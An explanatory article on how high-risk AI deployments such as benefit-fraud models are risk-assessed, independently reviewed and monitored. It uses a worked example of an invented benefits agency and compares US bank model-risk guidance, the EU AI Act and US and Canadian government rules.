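# Independent review and continuous monitoring of high-risk AI deployments

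## Who assesses an AI system's risks and who reviews the assessment

Banks use artificial intelligence to decide on loans, hospitals to read scans, and governments to check benefit claims. Before such a system goes live, the organisation behind it usually writes a risk assessment, which covers what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and what the organisation will do about it. Most often this is a self-assessment, meaning that the assessor belongs to the team that builds or deploys the system, and that team's own organisation approves the result. Independent review brings in people who did not write the assessment and do not gain from its conclusion. In continuous monitoring, which starts once the system is live, staff repeatedly measure the system's behaviour against thresholds they set in advance and follow an agreed response when it crosses one.

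For example, a public agency that pays benefits might introduce a model to reduce its losses from fraud and error. The model ranks new claims by how suspicious they look, and investigators start at the top of the list. Claimants wait for their money while investigators look into their claims. The project team writes the risk assessment, which includes the risk that the model unfairly sends disabled claimants to investigation more often than other people whose claims are just as sound.

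Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) assesses the fairness of its own fraud-detection model. Since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the department has used machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. An early internal analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In a later fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, officials weighed the statistics alongside wider factors and treated the model as a "reasonable and proportionate" control. They may well be right, since a disparity can have an innocent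 explanation, but they were judging a control that their own department wanted.

### How a team scores a risk

The invented agency could use the method in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which the UK government published on 8 September 2026. A team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact, then multiplies the two scores.

| Mark | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare (below 5%) | Negligible |
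| 2 | Unlikely (5–20%) | Minor |
| 3 | Possible (20–50%) | Moderate |
| 4 | Likely (50–80%) | Major |
| 5 | Almost certain (above 80%) | Catastrophic |

The team compares the score with the organisation's risk appetite, meaning the nature and extent of the risks it is willing to take. Under *The Orange Book*, the UK government's general guide to risk management, the board is responsible for setting that appetite. The toolkit describes appetite in words, on five levels from "averse" to "eager". On fairness, for example, a "cautious" department takes on only projects with "little chance of any significant impact" on people's rights, and only where the benefits outweigh the risk. The guidance gives no score above which a risk exceeds appetite, so a department that wants a numerical threshold has to set its own. Departments also have less central help than before, because the government withdrew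 its separate guidance note on risk appetite as out of date in July 2026, according to govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks edits to official web pages.

Suppose the agency's board accepts risk scores up to 12. The project team first rates the fairness risk 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, for a score of 16, so it must change something or ask the board for an exception. At the next meeting, somebody argues that "likely" is too pessimistic, and the team lowers the likelihood rating to 3. The score drops to 12, which is within the board's limit, even though nobody has changed the model, its data or the investigators' instructions.

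A team can choose the lower mark in good faith. If a trial suggests that the chance lies somewhere between 40% and 60%, both marks are defensible, because the two bands meet at 50%. Revising an estimate from 51% to 49% changes the score by the same amount as a real fall from 79% to 21%. Evidence about a new system is also usually thin. The toolkit acknowledges the lack of historical data and points teams to a mixture of past records, model tests, expert judgement and trials. Sometimes the lower mark is correct, for example after a trial turns out better than the team feared. The risk register shows the same 12 in each case, so a reader can't tell why the mark was chosen unless the team has written down its reasons.

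The team using the toolkit also has discretion over the impact mark. When a risk has several possible outcomes, the team may weight them or take the highest. If the unfair treatment rates 4 and a second outcome rates 2, equal weights give an impact of 3, and 4 × 3 is again 12. Under the stricter rule in *The Orange Book*, the assessor rates the worst credible case.

A reader from outside the team might also recheck the toolkit's table of impacts. A delay of more than 24 hours in access to a service counts as level 5 in that table, and an investigation into a benefit claim can easily delay a payment for longer than that. With impact at 5, even the reduced likelihood gives a score of 3 × 5 = 15, which puts the risk outside appetite again. Noticing this takes no technical skill, only a reader who isn't hoping for a particular answer.

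The toolkit's suggested treatments for bias include testing by individuals and teams independent of the project, to counter "implicit biases, groupthink and sunk cost fallacy". It also lists adversarial testing by outside experts as a treatment for poor performance. Both are options in an appendix, and a team could complete the scoring without using either.

### The possible checkers, from near to far

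The agency has roughly six kinds of checker to choose from. The table lists them by their distance from the project team.

| Checker | Who appoints and pays | What the checker can see | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague outside the project | The agency, often the same director | Code, data, drafts and the team's private doubts | Friendships, and often the same targets |
| A separate risk function | The agency's management | Most documents, on request | A career in the agency, but less stake in the launch date |
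| Internal audit | The agency, with a reporting line to its board | Nearly everything, after time spent learning the system | The agency's reputation |
| An outside firm that the agency pays | The agency | Whatever the contract allows | The next contract |
| An auditor whom someone else chooses and pays | Parliament, a court or another public body | Whatever the terms of appointment secure | Little |
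| A regulator | The state, under statute | Whatever its legal powers reach, often only after launch | Little in the project, some in its own record |

The first three rows broadly follow the three lines model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk inside an organisation. In *The Orange Book*'s version, the first line is the managers who run an activity and own its risks (in the example, the project team and its director). The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who set requirements, monitor the first line and support it with expertise. The third line is internal audit, which evaluates how well the other two work. The board sits above all three, while independent inspectorates and bodies such as the National Audit Office, which audits government departments, sit outside the organisation. The *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the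 profession's international association, include a revised version of the model dated 8 July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the revision keeps the core structure.

All three lines work for the same employer. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, therefore treats them as forms of first-party review, in which a company assesses its own products. Second-party reviewers have a contract with the organisation they examine, and third-party reviewers are more independent still.

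Even the internal lines can overlap in practice. The toolkit's "AI risk management team" includes the engineers who build a model, the lawyers, the security staff and the officer who oversees AI governance. An agency that follows this advice gets a wide range of expertise, but its first and second lines then write the assessment together. The agency still needs someone else to provide what US bank regulators call effective challenge, which requires expertise, enough independence and the standing to force changes.

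The terms of an auditor's appointment can matter as much as its label. Bogen compares two outside audits of hiring software, both in the fourth row of the table. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing company ORCAA. HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Pymetrics, another hiring company, funded academics through a research grant to their university and paid before they delivered any results. Its contract barred it from editing or withholding findings, except to protect proprietary information, and the researchers published the contract. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.

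An independent reviewer can also rely on evidence from the organisation it is reviewing. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, looked at DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. The authority said it was "assured" that the department had effective safeguards against unnecessary bias (IMA, 2026). It had discussed the department's fairness assessment with officials and drew on DWP's published transparency record and reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator. The authority has no stake in the model, but at least two of the documents behind its conclusion came from the department that runs it.

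### What closeness buys and what it costs

People close to a system can learn things that outsiders struggle to find out. Bogen lists technical details, what colleagues say candidly and the organisation's plans. Insiders can also act before launch, and with full access to a model they can trace why it fails and test remedies. Journalists and academics with no formal tie to the organisation often have to test whatever version is public, when harm may already have begun, and they may not notice when the developer updates it. Testing only outputs can also miss problems, since a system can pass a statistical test for bias while relying on unacceptable stereotypes. In the benefits example, an academic could not test even the outputs, because the agency does not let the public query its ranking.

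Organisations that assess their own AI systems have an interest in the result. Their staff may need a manager's approval to pursue a line of inquiry or share what they find. An organisation that designs its own tests can choose those most likely to give good results, and Bogen cites research in which companies often failed to act on bad results from their internal evaluations. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, reached a similar view after a public consultation. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) describes internal evaluations as more mature than independent ones and as a good starting point for them, but judges self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient", partly because organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

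Requiring organisations to publish their self-assessments would let anybody check them, but a software trade group told NTIA that companies expecting publication would look less hard and find fewer problems. The group is an interested party, but the incentive it describes is real. The benefits agency's project team, for example, might hesitate to write "likely" beside "discriminates against disabled claimants" in a document that newspapers will read. A reviewer who sees the full assessment in confidence and does not answer to the project's director avoids part of the problem.

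Greater independence does not have to bring an equal loss of access to information. Internal auditors have some of both, and a regulator with legal powers can demand documents that no academic will see. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) says internal auditors should be independent of management while still sharing information with it.

### Providers and deployers

The example has so far treated the system as the agency's own, but often two organisations are involved. The provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. If the agency buys its ranking model from a software company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency's data scientists build the model, the agency is both.

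When the agency buys the model from the company, neither has all the knowledge that a risk assessment needs. The company knows how it trained the model and where earlier versions failed. The agency knows who its claimants are and what happens to them after the model ranks them near the top of the list. An assessor on either side therefore has to trust some of what the other side says. The toolkit covers both purchased and in-house systems. Its options for deployers include testing third-party components and setting up a process for suppliers to report known faults.

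The provider can also change the model after the deployer has finished its assessment. UK officials have drafted a rule for this in *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a "reference operating model" for the public sector on a government website. Under the draft rule, when a supplier changes a model, a public service using it should presume that it must pause until staff have validated the new version. How strictly this applies depends on the system's risk tier.

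### Risk tiers

A system's risk tier sets how much checking it gets. The tier applies to the whole system, unlike the 1-to-25 score, which rates a single risk. Version 1.0 of the reference operating model, from May 2026, has four tiers.

| Tier | Typical uses | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Internal lookups, searches of non-personal content | Basic testing, usage logs, light privacy and security checks |
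| R2, medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | Wider testing, a screen for bias, alerts when performance drifts |
| R3, high | Benefits triage, case prioritisation, advice with real consequences for citizens | Formal validation, expert panels, thorough adversarial testing, a human in the loop |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, vulnerable groups, statutory functions | Independent assurance, external audit, full traceability, quarterly re-certification |

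The operating model also sets minimum accuracy figures for each tier. The model is provisional, as the web page that links to it, *AI Technology Enablement*, has an "Alpha" label and a notice that the content is work in progress and not an official GOV.UK page.

The benefits agency's model could belong in R3 or R4. "Benefits triage" and "case-prioritisation" are R3's own examples, but many people who claim benefits are vulnerable and paying benefits is normally a statutory function, which both point to R4. At R3 the agency must test the model's accuracy for different groups of claimants, but its own staff can do that. At R4 it also needs an external fairness audit and an independent test campaign. If the agency buys the model and the supplier later changes it, at R3 the agency pauses the affected process and revalidates, while at R4 it halts the service until the senior official responsible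 has signed off the new version.

The agency therefore makes the same kind of judgement twice, first when it rates each risk and again when it places the whole system in a tier. The tier can determine whether anyone outside the agency examines the individual ratings, and under the operating model the service owner is accountable for the tier placement.

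## What an independent reviewer does

An independent reviewer tests someone else's risk assessment against evidence and then tries to get the faults fixed. US bank regulators have written the most developed standard for this work, because banks relied on statistical models for lending and trading long before the current wave of AI. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, took "effective challenge" as its guiding principle. It was issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and its edition is titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

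On 17 April 2026 all three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 11-7 describes the practical steps of a review in more detail than SR 26-2 does. Neither document binds a benefits agency, but a reviewer there could follow the same steps.

Under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have stronger incentives to find fault when they work apart from the developers and when the organisation's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence means knowing enough about modelling to analyse the system. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior managers, and without it a reviewer's correct findings may be ignored. Suppose the invented benefits agency gives the job to a statistician in its separate risk function, who reports to the board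 rather than to the project's director.

### Scope and access

The statistician first turns the assessment into statements that evidence could prove wrong. The project team has written that the model "treats disabled claimants fairly", which could mean several things. Both sides settle on a narrower statement, that among people with valid claims, disabled claimants are at most 1.25 times as likely as others to be investigated. They agree on the limit before anybody sees new results, because afterwards each side would know which limit suited it.

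The scope also has to include the algorithm's inputs and how its results are presented. The FDIC guidance divides a model into inputs, processing and reports, and calls for banks to validate all three. In the benefits example, the inputs include appointment records from another office, and the report is the ranked list on an investigator's screen. An accurate ranking can still do harm if the screen labels the top claims "fraud" and investigators believe the label.

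To test any of this, the reviewer needs the data, the code, the change log and time with staff. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, set a useful standard for documentation, which should let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates and what its limits are. The statistician also asks for old drafts of the risk register, because only they show that the team lowered its score for the likelihood of unfair treatment from 4 to 3. Interviews with the developers save a lot of time, but SR 11-7 warns that a developer "cannot be relied on as an objective or sole source". The statistician therefore also talks to investigators, who know which kinds of claim the model keeps sending them for no good reason.

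### Testing the design and the results

Before running anything, the reviewer asks whether the design suits the purpose, which the bank regulators call conceptual soundness. The agency's team trained its model on past investigations, because the agency only knows the truth about claims that somebody investigated. If investigators focused on people with irregular paperwork, the model has learned their habits along with any real signs of fraud. One of its inputs is the number of appointments a claimant has missed, which may point to a false claim or to illness. Under the 2011 guidance, developers who use a stand-in like this should identify, justify and document it.

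The reviewer can't repeat every test. A sensible selection includes the tests the launch depends on, a few chosen at random so that the team can't predict them, and at least one that the team never ran. For example, the statistician adds a single missed appointment to a sample of claims and reruns the model. If a typical claim jumps from 30,000th place to 3,000th, the model relies heavily on one weak clue. The FDIC guidance treats large changes in output after small changes in input as a possible sign of an unstable model, and it recommends changing several inputs together to expose unexpected interactions.

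The statistician next compares the model's rankings with real outcomes. The agency has run a pilot in which the model ranked 100,000 claims and investigators looked into the top 5,000. The project team reports that 40% of investigations found an incorrect claim, both for disabled claimants and for everyone else, and concludes that the model is fair. The statistician uses the same pilot to calculate a different figure.

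| | Disabled claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the pilot | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Investigated | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Investigated and found incorrect | 800 | 1,200 |
| Investigated and found sound | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| All sound claims (estimate) | 19,000 | 76,000 |
| Share of sound claims investigated | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Both calculations are correct. The team measured how often an investigation finds something, while the statistician measured how often an honest claimant faces one. Honest disabled claimants are 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation as other honest claimants, far above the agreed limit of 1.25.

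Estimating the number of all sound claims takes extra work because nobody investigated the other 95,000. The statistician asks investigators to check a random 1,000 of these from each group, and they find 11 incorrect claims among the disabled claimants and 36 among the others. Scaling up these results gives about 200 incorrect claims that the model missed in the first group and about 2,800 in the second. The model therefore caught roughly 80% of the incorrect claims from disabled people but only 30% of those from everyone else, so the agency had reason to investigate on financial grounds alone.

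A team's tests on data it set aside during development are useful, but according to the 2011 guidance they "are not substitutes for back-testing", which compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period that the developers did not use. In this case, the set-aside data came from the same old investigations as the training data, so it would have had the same bias.

### Challenging the scores

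The statistician returns to the risk register, where unfair treatment of disabled claimants has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4. It has already happened in the pilot, so the likelihood should be 5. The impact should also be 5, because investigations delay payments. The score rises from 12 to 25, more than twice the board's limit.

Finding risks that the team left out is harder, because the reviewer has no mark to dispute. The reviewer can follow a claim from start to finish and ask at each stage who could be harmed. The reviewer can also look beyond the single model. The bank regulators want reviewers to consider risks in aggregate, including cases where several models share the same data. If the agency's identity checks use the same address records as its fraud model, one wrong address could stop a person's payments twice, and each project team might think the second stop was somebody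 else's problem.

The reviewer should also be wary when a model's users are satisfied with it. According to the FDIC guidance, users are less likely to challenge results that favour them, and may assume that the risk is low because the model benefits the institution. For example, a fraud team that has just recovered money from 2,000 claims has little reason to ask about the 3,000 people it investigated needlessly.

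### Findings, fixes and the decision

The reviewer grades each finding by what would happen to claimants if nobody acted, and agrees with the team on a fix and a deadline. For the benefits model, the list of findings might look like this.

| Finding | Grade | Agreed fix | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disabled claimants are 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation | Critical | Rebuild the model without missed appointments and repeat the pilot | Before launch |
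| Payments stop during investigations | High | Pay part of the claim in the meantime | Before launch |
| Investigators don't record why they skip a highly ranked claim | Medium | Add a required field to the case screen | Three months after launch |
| Nobody recorded why the likelihood mark fell | Low | Give a reason for every change of mark | Two weeks |

Skipped claims belong on the list because they are what bankers call overrides, cases in which staff set the model's output aside. According to the 2011 guidance, a high rate of overrides often means that a model needs revision. The reviewer retests the system when the deadline for a fix arrives, because a fix can fail. For example, removing missed appointments from the model's inputs might achieve little if late forms give the model the same information.

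The project team may not accept the grades. It could argue that investigating a disabled claimant is just as productive as investigating anyone else, so the model doesn't waste anyone's time. That's a reasonable point, and more statistics won't settle the dispute, because it is about how much weight honest claimants should get. The reviewer writes down both positions and sends them to whoever makes the decision. Under the 2011 guidance, validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings higher. A written dissent also protects the reviewer, because people may later remember less disagreement than there was.

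The last step is to approve the system, restrict it or refuse it. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found significant deficiencies during validation should forbid use of the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until staff had resolved them, and it should reject a model whose faults were too severe to repair. In the benefits example, the statistician recommends refusal until a second pilot meets the 1.25 limit. The agency could also launch with restrictions, using the ranking only for claims that it continues to pay in full. Because the score is 25, the board decides, and if it launches the system anyway, its minutes will record what it knew.

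### What US regulators changed in 2026

A bank could still run the same review under SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis (comparing the model's outputs with real results) and ongoing monitoring of the live model as the three parts of validation. It defines effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective experts who evaluate model risk and effect appropriate changes" throughout a model's life. The new guidance is less strict about who does this work and what happens as a result.

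| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing to bring about changes |
| Who validates | Generally people with no role in developing or using the model and no stake in the result | People independent enough to stay objective |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
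| Reasons to use a model before validation is complete | Too little data, or other limitations | Certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| Response to serious faults | Forbid or tightly restrict use; reject a model beyond repair | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model |
| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

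The exception for urgent business needs has conditions, including attention to the model's limitations and controls on its use. But a project director can describe almost any launch as urgent, and a reviewer with little standing will find it hard to disagree.

SR 26-2 also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", so a bank examiner can't fault a bank merely for ignoring it. A footnote preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. It also cites the regulators' existing rules on the status of guidance, so the limit is not entirely new. But the tone has changed since 2011, when the Federal Reserve told all banking organisations to make their policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations". Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner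 Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* covers a wider dispute about such limits, in which the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can consult the guidance if it scores loan applications with a statistical model, but if it has a language model read them, the regulators tell it only to let its general risk management guide the controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must resolve many of their concerns about AI themselves. Another American Banker article, *Regulatory silence on generative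 AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that existing expectations for risk management still apply to the excluded systems.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request does not seem to have appeared. The OCC's list of *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, does not include it, although the list skips one number from the week after the promise.

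On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners to use in reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", its new name for AI following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and under it uses with higher consequences "may warrant" more independent validation. It ranks risk by consequences rather than sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need more checking than an advanced one that only drafts memos. As the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for the banks themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group of state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has also published questions, document lists and risk tiers that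 state examiners may use.

British and Canadian supervisors define models more broadly than US supervisors do. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* (2023), or SS1/23, makes independent validation one of its five principles. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, whereas the US definition requires a quantitative estimate. SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. In Canada, *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. After it takes effect in May 2027, reviewers and chatbot owners at Canadian banks will find it harder to argue that chatbots fall outside model review.

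### When a vendor withholds code and data

Many reviewers never get the code because vendors treat it as a trade secret, and the training data may contain other customers' records. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank might not receive the code, data or methodology, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. Its attachment, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for banks to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, then monitor the model and analyse its outcomes. A bank that customises a vendor's model should also document, justify and evaluate the changes.

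If the benefits agency had bought its ranking model from a vendor, the statistician could still have produced the whole table of pilot results using only the ranked list, the agency's records and the investigators' findings. Comparing outputs with outcomes is the strongest test available to a reviewer without access to the code, and the vendor can't easily prevent it.

The statistician could also test the model with pairs of invented claims that differ in one respect. Changing only the disability field might have no effect, because the vendor may have left that field out of the model. The reviewer also has to vary things that tend to accompany disability, such as missed appointments and gaps in employment.

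A reviewer can also build a simple comparison model from the agency's data and examine the claims on which it and the agency's model disagree most. The 2011 guidance recommends such benchmarks but urges caution in interpreting them. The comparison model may be the one that is wrong, and close agreement can be falsely reassuring, particularly when both models were trained on the same past investigations.

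Testing from outside can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The reviewer would have to test about 3,000 claims to cut that chance to 5%. Someone reading the code might spot the same fault in an afternoon. Outside testing also gives little idea of why a model fails, which makes it harder to judge whether the vendor's fix will last.

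For these reasons the reviewer should ask for more than the vendor first offers. SR 26-2 allows outside parties to validate vendor products, so a specialist could inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and report only the conclusions. Ideally, the agency secures this access before it signs the contract, along with the vendor's own test results and notice of any change to the model. US rules in this area may soon change. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a new draft in September, and the OCC extended the comment period in November. If the vendor refuses everything, the reviewer can still recommend narrower use or a different supplier. The agency has reason to rely less on a model when the vendor is secretive about it, and it shouldn't repeat to the public any fairness claim it can't test.

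### Whether structure matters less than rigour

According to SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". The regulators say they drew on supervisory experience and industry comments, but they give no figures to support this claim.

A separate review department achieves little if its staff can't follow the mathematics or only check that the forms are complete. JPMorgan Chase had a dedicated model review group in 2012, and the group approved a flawed risk model shortly before the bank lost about $6 billion on trades. Developers can do some checks better than anyone else, as the 2011 guidance acknowledged, but an independent party should still review that work and add its own checks. If only two people in a small organisation understand its model, it is better for one to check the other's work thoroughly than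 to give the job to a distant committee.

The idea is also older than the new guidance. In 2011 the regulators wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it "by actions and outcomes". They proposed looking at the problems reviewers found, how managers responded and how often reviews led to changes in a model. By that standard, a review team that has examined 40 models without prompting any changes should explain why, even if it is formally independent.

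But rigour partly depends on structure. According to the FDIC guidance, reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are further from its development. In the benefits example, any competent statistician could have calculated the ratio of 2.7, but one who worked for the project's director might in good faith have chosen the team's 40% figure instead, or might have mentioned the ratio in conversation and left it out of the report. SR 26-2 itself requires "sufficient independence" and organisational standing for effective challenge, and it warns of conflicting incentives between reporting lines.

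Structure is also much easier to inspect than rigour. An outsider can find out in an hour whom a reviewer reports to and who sets the reviewer's pay. Judging rigour means repeating part of the review, which takes access, skill and weeks of work. A standard based on rigour therefore needs someone to check how rigorous the work is, and SR 26-2 gives that role mainly to internal audit, which evaluates whether a bank's practices are "rigorous and effective". *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports risk managers' warnings that the US is replacing supervisors with auditors and that this could compromise independence.

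The regulators' claim is therefore sound for judging a finished review, but it is a much weaker reason to worry less about who carries out the next one. A bank with strong reviewers and attentive examiners could probably arrange its departments however it liked. At the benefits agency, no examiner will repeat the calculations, so the main assurance that the board will learn of the 2.7 ratio is that the statistician reports to it.

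## Where rules require an outside reviewer and where self-assessment is enough

The benefits agency chose to appoint a statistician to challenge its assessment, but some laws and government rules make review compulsory. They differ on who can be a reviewer and whether the reviewer can stop a launch. The EU's AI Act lets outside reviewers block a few kinds of system and lets most providers assess themselves. US federal agencies may use a reviewer from their own staff, Canadian departments pick an expert, and New York City and Illinois rely on yearly audits.

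### The EU's internal control route

The AI Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems that are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits and credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The second group is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Before anyone sells or uses a system in either group, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

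Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. In every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider does it alone, through a procedure called internal control. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*, this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is an outside organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

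Internal control consists of three checks, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces from the Act:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and documenting AI, meets the Act's standard.
2. The provider examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the legal requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy.
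3. The provider verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the live system are consistent with that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. None of the three checks requires a new test or a person who didn't work on the system. If the invented benefits agency were in an EU country and had built its own model, it would be the provider. The Act would require its team to look for bias because the system is high-risk. A careful team might calculate that honest disabled claimants are 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation, but a less careful one could write down its reassuring 40% figure, confirm that the documentation was complete and sign.

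### When the EU requires a notified body

Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance, categorise them by their bodies or infer their emotions. Their providers can assess them through internal control only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or the Commission's own substitute specifications. A provider must go to a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied only part of the standard. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body reviews only the restricted part.

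Whether a biometric system needs outside review depends on the available standards as well as on how dangerous the system is. A provider of face recognition, for example, must use an outside reviewer until relevant standards or specifications exist, and can then assess itself if it follows them in full.

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. The provider can't put the system on the market without the notified body's approval, which makes this route unusually strong on standing, one of the three elements of effective challenge. After launch, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system.

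The provider normally chooses which notified body to use. Article 43 makes an exception for systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities and for EU institutions. A public supervisory authority assesses these systems instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, adds another exception for systems under the direct supervision of the Commission's AI Office. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body and the provider pays it.

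Providers of AI in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Software that reads hospital scans is usually a medical device, and EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most such software. Some other product laws allow manufacturers to assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 still allows this for products containing high-risk AI if the manufacturer has also applied standards or specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

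In the EU, outside reviewers will therefore often have assessed the software that reads a hospital's scans but not a benefits agency's fraud model, although both can do serious harm. This is largely because product safety law had professional inspectors long before the AI Act, while no comparable profession existed for certifying benefits software.

### When the EU requirements take effect

The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union gave late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as its main reasons. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act containing Article 43, so the assessment procedure is already law, but the requirements it tests against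 do not yet apply.

Systems already on the market have more time to comply. If a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A fraud model that an EU benefits agency launches in January 2027 and leaves unchanged could run for three and a half years before the Act requires even a self-assessment.

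A system that has been through conformity assessment must be assessed again if it is substantially modified. For most stand-alone systems, that means another self-assessment. If a system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Separately, providers must monitor live systems and report serious incidents.

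### Reviewers inside and outside government

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, requires an independent review before an official accepts the risk of using "high-impact" AI, but it does not require an outside reviewer. The rule is in OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). According to *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety".

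Under the current memo, the reviewer can work for the same agency if they did not help develop the system, as Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis. The previous administration's memo gave the review to the agency's Chief AI Officer or an advisory board. Now a benefits agency could assign it to a competent employee on another team, even if that team's director also wants the system launched.

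The Chief AI Officer can also waive the review and other minimum safeguards, for example if compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical operations or increase risk overall. The agency must track its waivers centrally, report them to OMB and release them publicly, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Small pilots are exempt from the full requirements if the Chief AI Officer approves and tracks them. Langevin found that the Department of Labor expected to issue no waivers, while the Department of Homeland Security had not disclosed whether it had any.

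The same officer has to promote AI adoption across the agency. Under the OMB memo, that officer also sets up the processes for deciding which systems are high-impact and for reviewing them. Even if the officer is conscientious, a reviewer whose findings delay a popular project may have to rely on the person responsible for speeding up such projects.

Canada asks for reviewers who are more independent of the project. Its directive on automated decisions applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. A department first completes an online questionnaire, and the score sets the system's impact level, from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high). Level 1 systems need no review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert reviewer at levels 2 and 3, and at least two experts and two independent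 reports at level 4.

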